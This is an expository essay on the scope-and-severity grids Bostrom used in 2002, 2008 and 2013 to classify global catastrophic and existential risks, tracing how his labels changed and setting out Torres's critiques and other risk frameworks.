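# Scope-and-severity grids for classifying global catastrophic and existential risks

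## Risk, magnitude and the purpose of a grid

A scope-and-severity grid sorts possible disasters by how many people they would affect and how badly. The best-known grids come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published the earliest in *Existential Risks* (2002). A larger version appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which he edited with the astrophysicist Milan Cirkovic, and he revised it again in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

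Each grid places existential risks in a far corner. These are risks of the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Since 2008, they have been classed as part of a wider group, global catastrophic risks, which covers serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. Writers on AI safety adopted both terms, and AI companies and legislators now use the word "catastrophic" too, though not always for harms of the same size. The grids cover every kind of loss, from a stolen car to human extinction, and are based on older ideas about risk.

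### Likelihood and size

In everyday speech, a risk is roughly a chance that something bad will happen. In technical usage, the word has several meanings. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists an unwanted event, its cause, its probability and its statistical expectation value. Speakers can easily switch between these meanings, as examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. "Risk" means a cause of disease in the claim that smoking is the most important health risk in industrialised countries, and a probability in the claim that a smoker's risk of a shortened life is about 50 per cent.

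The expectation value is the probability of a loss multiplied by a measure of its severity, commonly the number of people killed. A one-in-a-hundred chance of an accident that kills 300 people comes to 3 expected deaths. Baum's *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* defines risk in general as the product of probability and magnitude. An unlikely disaster can therefore outweigh a frequent nuisance if it is large enough. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, the cosmologist Martin Rees asks readers to apply to global catastrophes the same multiplication that leads people to buy insurance.

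In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) prefer to describe risk as probability *and* consequence rather than probability times consequence, because the product makes very different prospects look alike. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of a single death both come to one expected death, yet few people would plan for them in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick therefore define a risk as the whole set of answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the damage would be. Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), giving a scenario, its probability and its damage. To draw the risk, they arrange the scenarios in order of increasing damage, add up the probabilities from the worst scenario backwards, and plot the chance of suffering at least each level of damage. They regard the resulting falling curve as the risk itself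 and the expected damage as only a summary of it.

They also separate a risk from a hazard. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. In their notation, a hazard is a triplet without its probability, leaving a scenario and its damage, (s, x), which is a good description of what Bostrom plots.

### Scope and severity

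Damage need not be a single number either. Kaplan and Garrick allow it several dimensions, such as lives lost and property lost. Bostrom divides it into scope and severity. Scope is how many people a harm affects (and, in the later grids, how many generations), while severity is how badly it affects them. Together they make up the harm's magnitude, and magnitude together with probability makes up its seriousness. Separating scope from severity distinguishes harms that a single total would treat as equal. For example, a thousand people who each lose an hour lose about as much time in total as one person who loses six weeks.

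Bostrom's own wording shifts from one publication to the next:

| Idea | 2002 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people | scope | scope | scope |
| How badly | intensity | intensity | severity |
| Both of these, with probability | magnitude | severity | seriousness |

The word to watch is "severity", which includes probability in 2008 and excludes it in 2013.

Any such scale presupposes a view of what counts as a loss. Bostrom acknowledges in his 2013 paper that people must specify a standard of evaluation before they can determine how serious a risk is. He adopts a simplified version of one family of moral theories, which assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Most people would agree without any theory that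 a harm is worse if it affects more people equally severely. Bostrom's assumptions matter most at the top of the scope axis, where nearly all the people at stake have yet to be born.

The grid plots scope on the vertical axis and severity on the horizontal axis. A stolen car affects one owner, who can recover or at least cope, so Bostrom classifies it as personal in scope and endurable in severity. A fatal car crash is also personal, but it sits further right, under "terminal" ("crushing" in the 2013 grid), the category for death or permanent and drastic loss. The later grids add the congestion caused by one extra vehicle, which sits higher because it affects drivers across a whole locality, and at the far left because none of them would notice it. The crash is worse than the theft because it has the same scope and greater severity. It is also obviously worse than the congestion, but the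 two positions alone don't establish this, because the crash is more severe while the congestion is wider in scope.

The labels on the axes are ordered categories, with no fixed distance between them. "Local" ranks above "personal" and below "global", but the step from one person to a locality might be a factor of a thousand or of several million. It is therefore meaningless to add or average the labels, or to multiply a scope such as "local" by a severity such as "endurable".

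By contrast, Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table, from a hearing on the transport of spent nuclear fuel, in which both axes are measured quantities. The number of people exposed is down the side, the radiation dose is along the top, and each cell gives a probability. For one train shipment of 1,000 miles, the chance of an accident that gives 1,000 or more people a dose of at least 100 mr (a unit of radiation) is about 6 in a million. For a dose of at least 100,000 mr, the chance is about 0.15 in a million. This table also sets scope against severity, but 1,000 people are exactly ten times as many as 100, so an analyst can calculate with every entry.

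Such a table is possible because the dose expresses what happens to each exposed person in the same unit. A tyranny and a famine share no such unit. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, describes two attempts to supply one: quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the person's health, and money, which risk-benefit analysts extend to all harms. It notes that critics object that both depend on controversial value assumptions. Rough categories need less agreement, because people only have to judge which harms are worse. Two people who would never agree on a price for a ruined life can still agree that it is worse than a stolen car.

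### Why probability is off the page

Engineers and safety managers use a chart that looks similar, the risk matrix, which plots likelihood against consequence. One axis might run from "rare" to "almost certain" and the other from "negligible" to "catastrophic", with colours from green to red showing how urgently the risks in each cell need action. A risk matrix puts the whole size of the harm on one axis, whereas Bostrom's grid splits it into scope and severity and leaves out likelihood. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, calls the 2008 diagram a matrix, which fairly describes its shape, but it is not a risk matrix in the engineers' sense. A fatal car crash and a fatal lightning strike share a cell on Bostrom's grid but would be far apart on a risk matrix, because crashes are much more common.

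Bostrom does take probability into account. In 2002 he remarks that a reader can superimpose it on the other two dimensions, and the texts of 2008 and 2013 both suggest adding it as a z-axis, perpendicular to the page. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, reads the 2008 scheme as resting on the definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequences. That seems only partly right. Bostrom and Cirkovic name three variables that "roughly characterize" a risk but give no formula for combining them, so a reader who agrees with Kaplan and Garrick in rejecting the product can use the diagram just as well. The multiplication appears in Rees's foreword and in the arguments that Bostrom later builds on the grid.

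Leaving probability out has a practical advantage, because probability is often harder to estimate than the size of the harm. Bostrom and Cirkovic compare asteroids with terrorism. Craters record past impacts and astronomers can sample the asteroids now in orbit, so analysts can estimate the probability of an impact fairly precisely. They have no comparable method for estimating the probability of a serious terrorist attack with a biological weapon in the next decade, or of a global totalitarian regime before the end of the century, and must rely on analogy, plausibility and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic think it would be a mistake to consider only the risks with good data, since that would exclude many of the largest.

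Very small probabilities are unreliable even when they have been calculated, because the calculation itself may be wrong, a point Bostrom's 2013 paper takes from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the real chance of the disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then contributes one in a million to the probability of the disaster, a thousand times the calculated figure. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general, and an author who plotted only the calculated figure would put the disaster in the wrong place on the grid.

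The grid does not directly show which risks should take priority. Baum describes global catastrophic risks as those of the highest magnitude, whatever their probability, so a disaster can belong in the far corner of the grid and still be almost impossible. The grid also does not show whether people can do anything about a risk. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if human action can make its probability much greater or smaller.

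### The need for a common scale

*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of existential risk research, dates the start of a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Scientists had issued warnings for decades, but mostly about one danger at a time: nuclear weapons after 1945, pesticides and overpopulation in the 1960s, and nuclear winter in the 1980s.

Three books appeared close in time to the grids. The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World*, on the science and ethics of human extinction, in 1996, and Bostrom and Cirkovic thank him for stimulating their interest in extreme risk. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees put the chance that civilisation would survive the next hundred years at perhaps 50 per cent. Beard and Torres think this estimate has little scientific value, but grant that it drew public and scholarly attention. Richard Posner, a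 judge on the US Court of Appeals, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004 and also wrote a chapter for the 2008 collection. By Baum's account, Posner used cost-benefit analysis in that chapter to argue that society should do much more against such risks, even on very weak assumptions about the value of humanity's survival.

Rees's book and Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) had already covered many threats in one volume. Putting them on one scale was harder, because specialists describe each danger in different terms. They describe asteroids by diameter and frequency. Bostrom, for example, cites an estimate, current in 2002, that a body at least one kilometre across strikes the Earth about once every half a million years. The natural figures for pandemics are rates of infection and death, and for nuclear war they are numbers of warheads. Machine intelligence beyond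 the human level had no track record. None of these figures can be converted into the others, but all four dangers could harm people, so the axes record how many people each could harm and how badly.

The motive for comparing these risks was largely practical. Bostrom and Cirkovic write, "Attention is scarce. Mitigation is costly." People who consider each danger separately may focus on the one or two that have caught the public or expert imagination and neglect others that are worse or easier to reduce. They may also adopt a precaution that guards against one danger but creates another. Baum agrees that only a joint study lets anyone ask which danger is most pressing. In response to the worry that such a broad book must lose quality, Baum points to what its subjects share, such as technologies that are both useful and dangerous and so raise the same problems for regulators.

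Intuition is a poor substitute for a scale when judging catastrophic risks. Rees observes in his foreword that people fret about carcinogens in food and one-in-a-million train crashes, yet during the Cold War most were in denial about the far greater risk of dying in a nuclear catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and contributed a chapter on cognitive biases to the same book, thinks people make odd moral judgements when the numbers are very large. He writes that people who would never dream of hurting a child hear about the possible end of the species and wonder aloud whether it deserves to survive.

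Authors can also sort dangers by cause, as the 2008 book does in its table of contents, with separate parts for risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Bostrom and Cirkovic call this division a convenience and admit that it is often arbitrary. An earthquake is natural, but how many people it kills depends heavily on where and how well they have built their houses. Sorting by cause helps someone looking for a place to intervene, but it does not show how much is at stake, since a minor earthquake and the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid both count as natural. On the grid they are far apart, and the asteroid is much closer to an engineered plague or a nuclear war that could kill on the same scale.

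## Bostrom's grids of 2002, 2008 and 2013

Bostrom's grid had six cells in 2002, twelve in 2008 and fifteen in 2013. Existential risks are at the top right of all three versions, in a cell labelled global and terminal in 2002, trans-generational and terminal in 2008, and pan-generational and crushing in 2013. Some labels changed meaning between versions, so a reader who knows only one can easily misread a text based on another.

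### The 2002 grid

In 2002 Bostrom used three scopes and two intensities, his word at the time for severity.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risks) |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Car is stolen | Death |

The copy of the paper on Bostrom's website has "fatal car crash" in place of "Death", which makes the bottom row consistent with the later grids.

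Scope here is the size of the population directly affected. A risk is "global" only if it affects the whole of humankind. Bostrom adds "and our successors" in brackets, so the top row already includes future people, although they have no row of their own.

A harm is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, even if it is hugely destructive. A terminal harm either annihilates its targets or permanently cripples them, so that they are far less able to live the kind of life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples for one person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. His examples for a whole people are permanent enslavement and genocide, and he notes that several Native American nations suffered genocide.

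"Endurable" therefore covers some terrible events. At the global level, Bostrom includes threats to biodiversity, moderate global warming, major worldwide recessions, a temporary cultural dark age, a world war fought with conventional weapons, and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade. He calls the last two extremely horrible and classes them as endurable only because humanity could eventually recover. He warns that an endurable risk may still be very serious and need not be acceptable.

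The same event can belong in two cells depending on which population is considered, so anyone using the grid has to choose a population first. The ten-year Reich would be endurable for humanity but could be terminal for a persecuted ethnic group. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could be terminal for the cities most likely to be targets, but Bostrom does not count it as an existential risk because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential.

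That choice causes a problem in the top row. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life as a whole or permanently and drastically hold it back. But he defines intensity as how badly *each individual* in the group would be affected. Ageing kills people everywhere, so by that measure it is global and terminal and belongs in the cell marked X. Yet humanity has always lived with ageing, so it is hardly a threat of extinction. The 2002 grid has no good place for a harm that kills individuals all over the world while the species survives.

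### The 2008 grid

Bostrom and Cirkovic added a column on the left and a row at the top. In the table below, the three lower rows give their examples, and the top row gives the category of risk that each cell represents.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-generational | *neither category* | *global catastrophic risk* | *existential risk* |
| Global | Global warming by 0.001 °C | Spanish flu pandemic | Ageing? |
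| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |

"Imperceptible" means barely noticeable. The 2002 grid had only two intensities, so anything short of terminal had to count as endurable, and losing a hair would have fallen in the same cell as having a car stolen. The new column is most useful in the global row. Warming of a thousandth of a degree would affect everyone on Earth, but nobody would call it a catastrophe. The 2008 grid can classify it as global in scope, like a pandemic, but imperceptible in severity.

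Bostrom and Cirkovic needed this distinction because their book covered a wider class of disasters than the 2002 paper. They place global catastrophic risks in four cells, which combine global or trans-generational scope with endurable or terminal intensity. Existential risks occupy one of the four. A global catastrophe in their sense can be endurable, and they give the 1918 influenza pandemic as their example.

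In 2002 "global" meant the whole of humankind, so strictly speaking a pandemic that missed a few islands would not have counted. In 2008 Bostrom and Cirkovic loosened the meaning, requiring only that a risk affect a large part of the human population and saying explicitly that some region of the world might escape unscathed. They also counted "other morally relevant beings" alongside people, although none of their examples in the lower rows depends on harm to animals.

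The biggest change is the new top row for trans-generational risks, defined in the 2008 text as those that affect the current population *and* all the generations that could come to exist after it. Existential risks moved up into this row, and their former cell, global and terminal, now contains "Ageing?". In 2002 a risk counted as existential if it was global and terminal, but from 2008 it also had to affect all future generations.

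Extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom and Cirkovic allow for this when they write that such disasters would "affect or pre-empt" future generations. Someone who thinks that people who never exist cannot be harmed can still use the row to show how long a loss lasts, without counting those people as victims.

Torres suspects that Bostrom and Cirkovic added the new row because of ageing. On this reading, they wanted to distinguish what happens to the members of a population from what happens to the population itself, since individuals grow old and die but their lineage continues. Bostrom and Cirkovic don't explain the row this way, so this is a guess, but it fits the placement of "Ageing?" in the cell that previously held existential risks.

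They don't explain the question mark either. It seems to be there because ageing belongs between the top two rows of the 2008 grid, which cover all possible generations and the present population. Unless someone finds a way to prevent it, ageing will kill the children and grandchildren of people alive today as well. If someone does, later generations will escape, so ageing need not affect everyone who could ever exist.

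### The 2013 grid

In 2013 Bostrom filled that gap with a fifth row and gave the right-hand column a new name.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One original Picasso painting destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | X (existential risks) |
| Trans-generational | Biodiversity reduced by one species of beetle | Global dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Global warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Ephemeral global tyranny |
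| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |

In the 2013 grid, a trans-generational risk affects humanity for "numerous generations", while a pan-generational risk affects it over all, or almost all, future generations. Ageing moves up a row and loses its question mark, because it can affect many generations without affecting all of them. A dark age also fits this grid better, because there is a row for things that last for centuries and then end. In 2002 Bostrom had to class it as a global endurable risk and add that it must be transitory.

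The words "almost all" also cover catastrophes that happen after some future generations have already lived. If a catastrophe struck in five hundred years and ruined everything afterwards, the generations before it would live normal lives. The 2008 definition, read strictly, would exclude this catastrophe because it required every future generation to be affected. The catastrophe would still affect nearly all the future generations that could have existed, which is enough under the 2013 wording.

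The examples in the top row show that permanence alone does not make a loss existential. A destroyed painting is gone for good, but most people would barely notice. The destruction of cultural heritage would be a real loss to every later generation, but they could still live good lives without that heritage. Bostrom reserves the cell marked X for risks that are *at least* pan-generational and *at least* crushing. He says "at least" because both axes could extend to the "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity that appear in brackets on the 2008 figure.

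"Crushing" means causing death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, which is almost word for word what "terminal" meant in 2008. The new name is less misleading, though every risk stays in the same column. "Terminal" suggests death, but the category had always included people who survive, such as Bostrom's life prisoners and permanently enslaved peoples. It also includes several kinds of existential catastrophe in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. Bostrom describes these, too, as "pan-generational crushing", which fits them better than "terminal" because such a civilisation might last for another million years.

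The 2013 figure keeps the label "global catastrophic risk". If the 2008 rule is applied to this taller grid, the category covers six cells, which are the endurable and crushing cells from the global row upwards. It would then be broad enough to include the thinning of the ozone layer and the destruction of cultural heritage, and much of it would be far less bad than the existential risks in the corner.

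### From recovery to generations

The three editions also treat lasting harm differently. The 2002 grid accounts for it mainly on the horizontal axis, where a global disaster is endurable if humanity could recover from it and terminal if not. Only terminal global disasters count as existential. The later grids define "endurable" as significant harm that does not completely ruin quality of life, without mentioning recovery. In those grids, how long the harm lasts largely determines its row.

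Tyranny shows the effect most clearly. In 2002 Bostrom classed a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as endurable because humanity would outlive it. In 2013 he put an "ephemeral global tyranny" in the crushing column. It still isn't an existential risk, but now because its scope is too narrow, since it crushes the people who live under it and then ends, rather than because its severity for humanity is too low. The later treatment seems better because it doesn't call the victims' lives endurable on the ground that other people will be free later.

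However, the move is incomplete because the definition of "crushing" still includes "permanent", so permanence counts on both axes. A permanent loss to an individual lasts for the rest of that person's life, while a permanent loss to humanity lasts for the rest of history. The 2013 grid works best if "permanent" on the horizontal axis has only the individual meaning and the rows show how many generations suffer the same fate.

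The definition of existential risk changed along with the grids. Beard and Torres call the 2002 wording, about annihilating intelligent life or curtailing its potential, "perhaps the most canonical". In 2008 Bostrom and Cirkovic replaced curtailed potential with reduced quality of life, relative to what would otherwise have been possible. In 2013 Bostrom returned to potential, now "for desirable future development", and specified that the extinction must be *premature*. This means that it happens before humanity reaches technological maturity, the stage at which its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

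The word "premature" keeps the definition from counting every extinction as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic had reported in 2008 that, on the best current guess, intelligent information processing cannot physically continue forever, so extinction is only a matter of time. If every extinction counted, an existential catastrophe would then be certain, and talking about reducing the risk of one would make little sense.

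### What "severity" means in each edition

"Severity" is the most confusing term. In 2013 it names only the horizontal axis. In 2008, Bostrom and Cirkovic define it by scope, intensity and probability together, but then place global catastrophic risks in the "high-severity upper-right corner" of a figure that leaves probability out, where the word can only mean scope and intensity. Readers therefore have to work out from context which of the three meanings applies.

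Two authors who use different senses of "severity" could agree on all the facts about particle colliders and still disagree about whether they pose a severe risk. Some people have worried that a high-energy experiment might destroy the Earth, though Bostrom and Cirkovic say that the objective risk is probably zero. In the 2013 sense, the severity of such a disaster is crushing, however unlikely it is. In the 2008 sense as first defined, severity also depends on probability, so the same risk might be much less severe than a common strain of influenza.

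Below, "severity" means the horizontal axis, even for the 2002 and 2008 grids. "Terminal" and "crushing" refer to the same column. "Trans-generational" is ambiguous without a date because it covered all possible generations in 2008 but only numerous generations in 2013.

### Six cases on the three grids

The table below tracks six cases across the three editions. A stolen car and genocide appear as examples in all three, influenza in 2008, and ageing in 2008 and 2013. The other positions follow from the definitions. In the nuclear war case, the survivors are assumed to rebuild eventually.

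| Case | 2002 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen car | Personal, endurable | Personal, endurable | Personal, endurable |
| A genocide | Local, terminal | Local, terminal | Local, crushing |
| The 1918 influenza | Global, endurable | Global, endurable | Global, endurable |
| Ageing | Global, terminal (if judged by individuals) | Global, terminal, with a question mark | Trans-generational, crushing |
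| A nuclear war that kills 99% of people | Global, endurable | Global, terminal | Global or trans-generational, crushing |
| Human extinction | Global, terminal | Trans-generational, terminal | Pan-generational, crushing |

The stolen car never moves, since all the revisions concern trivial harms or very large ones.

Genocide also stays in the same cell, but the 2013 text justifies this better. Bostrom there defines "local" as affecting a geographical region *or a distinct group*, so the destruction of a people counts as local even if its members live all over the world. The placement is still hard to reconcile with the 2008 book. Bostrom and Cirkovic include the Nazi genocides in a list of past global catastrophes because of the number of deaths, but their grid puts genocide in the local row, outside the four cells for global catastrophic risks. The best explanation is probably that the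 cell is for a typical genocide and the largest ones belong in a higher row, but the figure doesn't make that distinction.

The 1918 influenza pandemic is on the same list of disasters, which Bostrom and Cirkovic limited to those that killed more than 10 million people. If "terminal" means causing death, the pandemic was terminal for the people it killed. Bostrom and Cirkovic evidently classed it as endurable because they were considering everyone alive in 1918, most of whom survived and recovered. A single cell has to describe the overall effect on a population whose members had very different fates.

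The position of ageing in the 2013 grid depends on the assumption that ageing will not go on for ever. Bostrom suggests that permanently losing any possibility of transforming human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. If that happened and ageing could never be cured, ageing would kill people in every future generation, and there would be a case for moving it up again, into the corner.

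The 99 per cent war comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose comparison between it and total extinction Bostrom quotes in 2013. Under the 2002 definitions, the war is endurable if humanity recovers, for the same reason that a conventional world war is, so nearly eight billion deaths in a population of today's size would share a cell with the thinning of the ozone layer. The later grids class the war as terminal or crushing because almost everyone dies, and its scope depends on how many generations it affects. In the 2013 grid, its scope is global if the survivors rebuild within a generation or two, and trans-generational if they need centuries.

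If the survivors never rebuild civilisation, the war is an existential catastrophe in all three grids, so its classification depends on a forecast about the distant future. Bostrom has been cautious about that forecast. In 2002 he left open whether people in stone-age conditions would be more or less resilient to extinction than other animals. In 2013 he wrote that one might expect civilisation to be rebuilt eventually, even after a complete collapse, and that anyone who describes a plausible permanent collapse must explain why recovery would fail.

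The risk of an all-out nuclear war and the war itself can belong in different cells, because the table classifies outcomes and a single risk can include several of them. Bostrom argued in 2002 that such a war poses an existential risk if nobody can be sure that it would not exterminate humankind. A government planning for nuclear war therefore faces an existential risk, even if the war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

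Human extinction is in the corner of every grid, but the criteria for that corner have become stricter. Writers who still define existential risks as "global and terminal" are using the 2002 scheme. On the 2013 grid, those two properties describe an ephemeral global tyranny.

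## The two axes tested on hard cases

The examples Bostrom chose fit his grid, but some other harms fit no cell or fit two. The vertical axis, scope, is inconsistent because the lower rows measure how many people are affected and the upper rows measure how many generations. On the horizontal axis, severity, it is unclear whether a harm counts as endurable when each person can endure it or when humanity as a whole can.

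### People and generations on one axis

The 2008 grid has no cell for a harm that is both personal and trans-generational. Torres criticised the grid in January 2015 using the example of a mutation in someone's germ cells, which produce eggs or sperm, that causes an illness people can live with. The mutation might affect only one person at any one moment, so the personal row seems to fit, but it can also pass down the generations with no fixed end. The trans-generational row covers only harms to humanity at large.

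Torres argues that "personal", "local" and "global" describe how far a harm reaches in space, while "trans-generational" describes how long it lasts, and that a harm can combine any reach in space with any reach in time. A mutation in an ordinary body cell may cause a cancer that the patient survives, and the harm ends with the patient. Superstorm Sandy, which struck New York in 2012, was a local event whose effects stayed within a generation. The bombing of Hiroshima was also local, but its effects have lasted for several generations. Sandy and Hiroshima share a row on Bostrom's grids, so the vertical axis cannot show this difference.

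Two weeks later Torres proposed a scheme that splits scope in two. Spatial scope is the number of people a harm affects at one moment (a "time slice"), and can be personal, local or global. Temporal scope concerns the number affected over a stretch of history (a "time segment"). It is "generational" if the harm lasts for one generation or a few, and "trans-generational" if the harm is more or less permanent. Severity is either endurable or terminal, so the scheme has twelve types of risk. Torres draws individual risks as dots and suggests making the more probable ones more opaque, which would restore probability to the diagram.

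The table below compares Torres's placements with those on the 2013 grid. Bostrom himself placed only ageing, and the other positions in the last column follow from his definitions.

| Case | Spatial scope (Torres) | Temporal scope (Torres) | Severity (Torres) | Cell on the 2013 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer that the patient survives | Personal | Generational | Endurable | Personal, endurable |
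| Inherited mutation that carriers survive | Personal | Trans-generational | Endurable | No obvious cell |
| Superstorm Sandy | Local | Generational | Endurable | Local, endurable |
| Volcanic winter of 6 to 10 years after the Toba supereruption | Global | Generational | Endurable | Global, endurable |
| Ageing | Global | Generational | Terminal | Trans-generational, crushing |
| Permanent, severely oppressive world regime | Global | Trans-generational | Endurable | Pan-generational, crushing |
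| Engineered pandemic that kills everyone | Global | Trans-generational | Terminal | Pan-generational, crushing |

Bostrom does not reply to Torres in these texts, but his 2013 wording allows a partial defence. He defines scope as the size of the population at risk, and "local" can mean a distinct group as well as a region. Suppose that each carrier of the mutation has two children, and that each child has an even chance of inheriting it. The expected number of carriers then stays at one per generation, so over a thousand generations the mutation is expected to harm about a thousand people. A line of descent is arguably a distinct group, which would make the mutation local and endurable.

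On this reading, the vertical axis is a rough count of the people affected across all of history, and Torres's objection that it mixes space with time is much weaker. The reading also fits Bostrom's assumption that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place. The drawback is that a thousand carriers spread over 25,000 years rank the same as a thousand people who catch food poisoning at a festival, although a doctor or a government would want to tell the two cases apart.

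Other risk analysts had already kept these properties apart. Klinke and Renn, in *Prometheus unbound* (1999), set out criteria for evaluating risks, which they developed in connection with advisory work for the German government. Their list includes the amount of damage, its probability and the uncertainty that remains after analysts have estimated the probability. It then separates three properties that Bostrom's grids combine:

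- *ubiquity*, the geographic spread of the damage
- *persistency*, how long the damage lasts
- *irreversibility*, the impossibility of restoring the earlier state

Klinke and Renn connect ubiquity with justice within a generation and persistency with justice between generations. That is a good reason not to add ubiquity and persistency together. People now alive can at least argue about who should bear widespread damage, but people born in two hundred years can't take part in the decision.

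Harm can also be persistent without being irreversible. Damage to the ozone layer, for example, lasts for decades, but the layer can recover. Torres's scheme blurs this distinction by defining "trans-generational" as roughly "permanent" or "irreversible". A dark age of five hundred years therefore has no clear place in it, since it lasts much longer than a few generations but ends. Even Hiroshima may need to be reclassified, because the February definitions count an effect on a few generations as generational. Bostrom's 2013 grid handles the dark age better, because it separates trans-generational harms from pan-generational ones. Torres knew of the pan-generational row but chose not to use it.

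More criteria would describe each harm more fully but make the grid less simple. Even three spatial scopes, three durations and three severities would make 27 cells. Klinke and Renn wanted criteria for designing a suitable response to each risk, so a long list is useful for their purpose. Bostrom mainly wanted to show how existential risks differ from other risks, and readers can see that more quickly on a grid with two axes.

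Ageing is harder to place than the mutation, and splitting scope does little to help. Torres classes ageing as global, terminal and generational because it kills every member of the population, but the population itself does not grow old and die. Yet if scope is judged by how many people a harm affects over a stretch of history, hardly anything has a wider scope than ageing. The mutation counts as trans-generational because it reaches one descendant after another, and ageing does too. By that standard, ageing would be global, terminal and trans-generational, which is how Torres defined an existential risk in the January article.

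Torres avoids this result by changing what is counted. For the mutation, Torres counts individual carriers, but for ageing, Torres asks whether the whole lineage ends. The real difficulty with ageing is therefore its severity, because ageing kills individuals without threatening the survival of the species, and a single label cannot express both.

### The person or the population

Bostrom's 2002 definition of intensity refers to "each individual in the group", but a few lines later he explains "endurable" and "terminal" by how intensely a risk would affect "the target population". The two phrases lead to the same classification for a stolen car, where the population is one person, and for a disaster that kills everyone at once, but they can lead to opposite classifications for cases between these extremes.

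Ageing is one such case, and universal infertility is the opposite one. If everyone became sterile tomorrow, nobody would die any earlier. People alive now might be unhappy, but many could live tolerable lives, and humanity would die out in a little over a century. Infertility is therefore endurable if severity is judged by the effect on each individual, but terminal if it is judged by the effect on the population. Bostrom seems to have judged by the population in 2002. He left a gradual loss of human fertility off his list of hazards because it seemed too *unlikely* to cause a "global terminal disaster", which implies that a complete loss would be one.

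A pandemic that killed 40 per cent of people would be harder to classify. In a world of 8 billion, 3.2 billion would die and 4.8 billion would survive. How badly "each individual" fares would therefore have no single answer, and an average would describe neither the dead nor the survivors. For humanity as a whole, the pandemic might be endurable. The survivors would be about as numerous as the world's population in the mid-1980s and would still have most of the world's knowledge, although it is uncertain how well their institutions would cope. If they recovered, the pandemic would be global and endurable on the 2002 grid.

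The later definitions seem to imply the opposite, since "terminal" in 2008 and "crushing" in 2013 both include causing death. Taken literally, a single death would be enough, but Bostrom and Cirkovic cannot have meant that, because they classed the 1918 influenza as endurable. It killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity on most estimates. A war that killed 99 per cent would surely count as crushing. The label has to change somewhere between these figures, but neither text gives a percentage, and 40 per cent is well inside that range.

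In 2013 Bostrom dropped the phrase about each individual and defined severity as how badly "this population" would be affected. This removed the contradiction between the two phrases of 2002 but did not settle how to classify a harm that kills some people and spares others. The new wording seems to favour the population, but the ephemeral global tyranny is crushing on the same grid only because of what it does to the people who live under it. The definition of crushing also refers to quality of life, which is a property of individual people.

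One way to handle such cases is to classify each affected group separately, as Bostrom did in 2002 with the ten-year Nazi-style Reich and the peoples it persecuted. In the 40 per cent pandemic, the dead alone would make up "a large part" of the human population, which is enough for global scope under the 2013 definition. The pandemic would then be global and crushing for those it killed, and global and endurable for the survivors. The 1918 pandemic killed too small a share of humanity to be classified as global and crushing for the dead, so it remains global and endurable.

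Two entries are less convenient than one, but a single entry based on the survivors' recovery would obscure billions of deaths. Two entries are also more useful before the event, when nobody knows which group they will be in and everyone has reason to care about both.

Torres's scheme divides scope into space and time, but this does not solve the problem. Torres calls the bombing of Hiroshima endurable because it caused significant harm without destroying quality of life completely, and adds in a note that one could simply say the locality endured it. The city did rebuild, but the bomb killed tens of thousands of its inhabitants, for whom the event was terminal.

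### What the severity labels include

Torres has three further complaints, all about the wording of the horizontal axis. One is that "imperceptible" should not be a separate column, because a barely noticeable harm is just one that is very easy to endure. Torres argues that endurability is a matter of degree, and that one could equally well add columns for "somewhat perceptible" and "quite perceptible".

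This fits the ordinary meaning of the words but not the definitions. Bostrom and Cirkovic had already defined an endurable risk as one that causes *significant* harm, which losing a hair does not. The 2013 text keeps that requirement, so the categories do not overlap in either grid. However, there is a gap between them. A common cold is more than barely noticeable but less than significant, so it is unclear where it belongs.

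Removing the column would cause a bigger problem, because Torres counts any event of global scope as a global catastrophic risk. With no category below "endurable", that would include global warming of a thousandth of a degree, which Bostrom and Cirkovic used as an example of a harm that is worldwide but trivial.

Torres also objects that people can survive some "terminal" outcomes, such as a life sentence, so the word can mean "endurable" with some extra conditions. Torres would restore the dictionary sense, in which a terminal event is an end, with a person either dead or alive and a species either extinct or extant. Bostrom's 2013 change of the name to "crushing" also makes the label fit the outcomes it covers.

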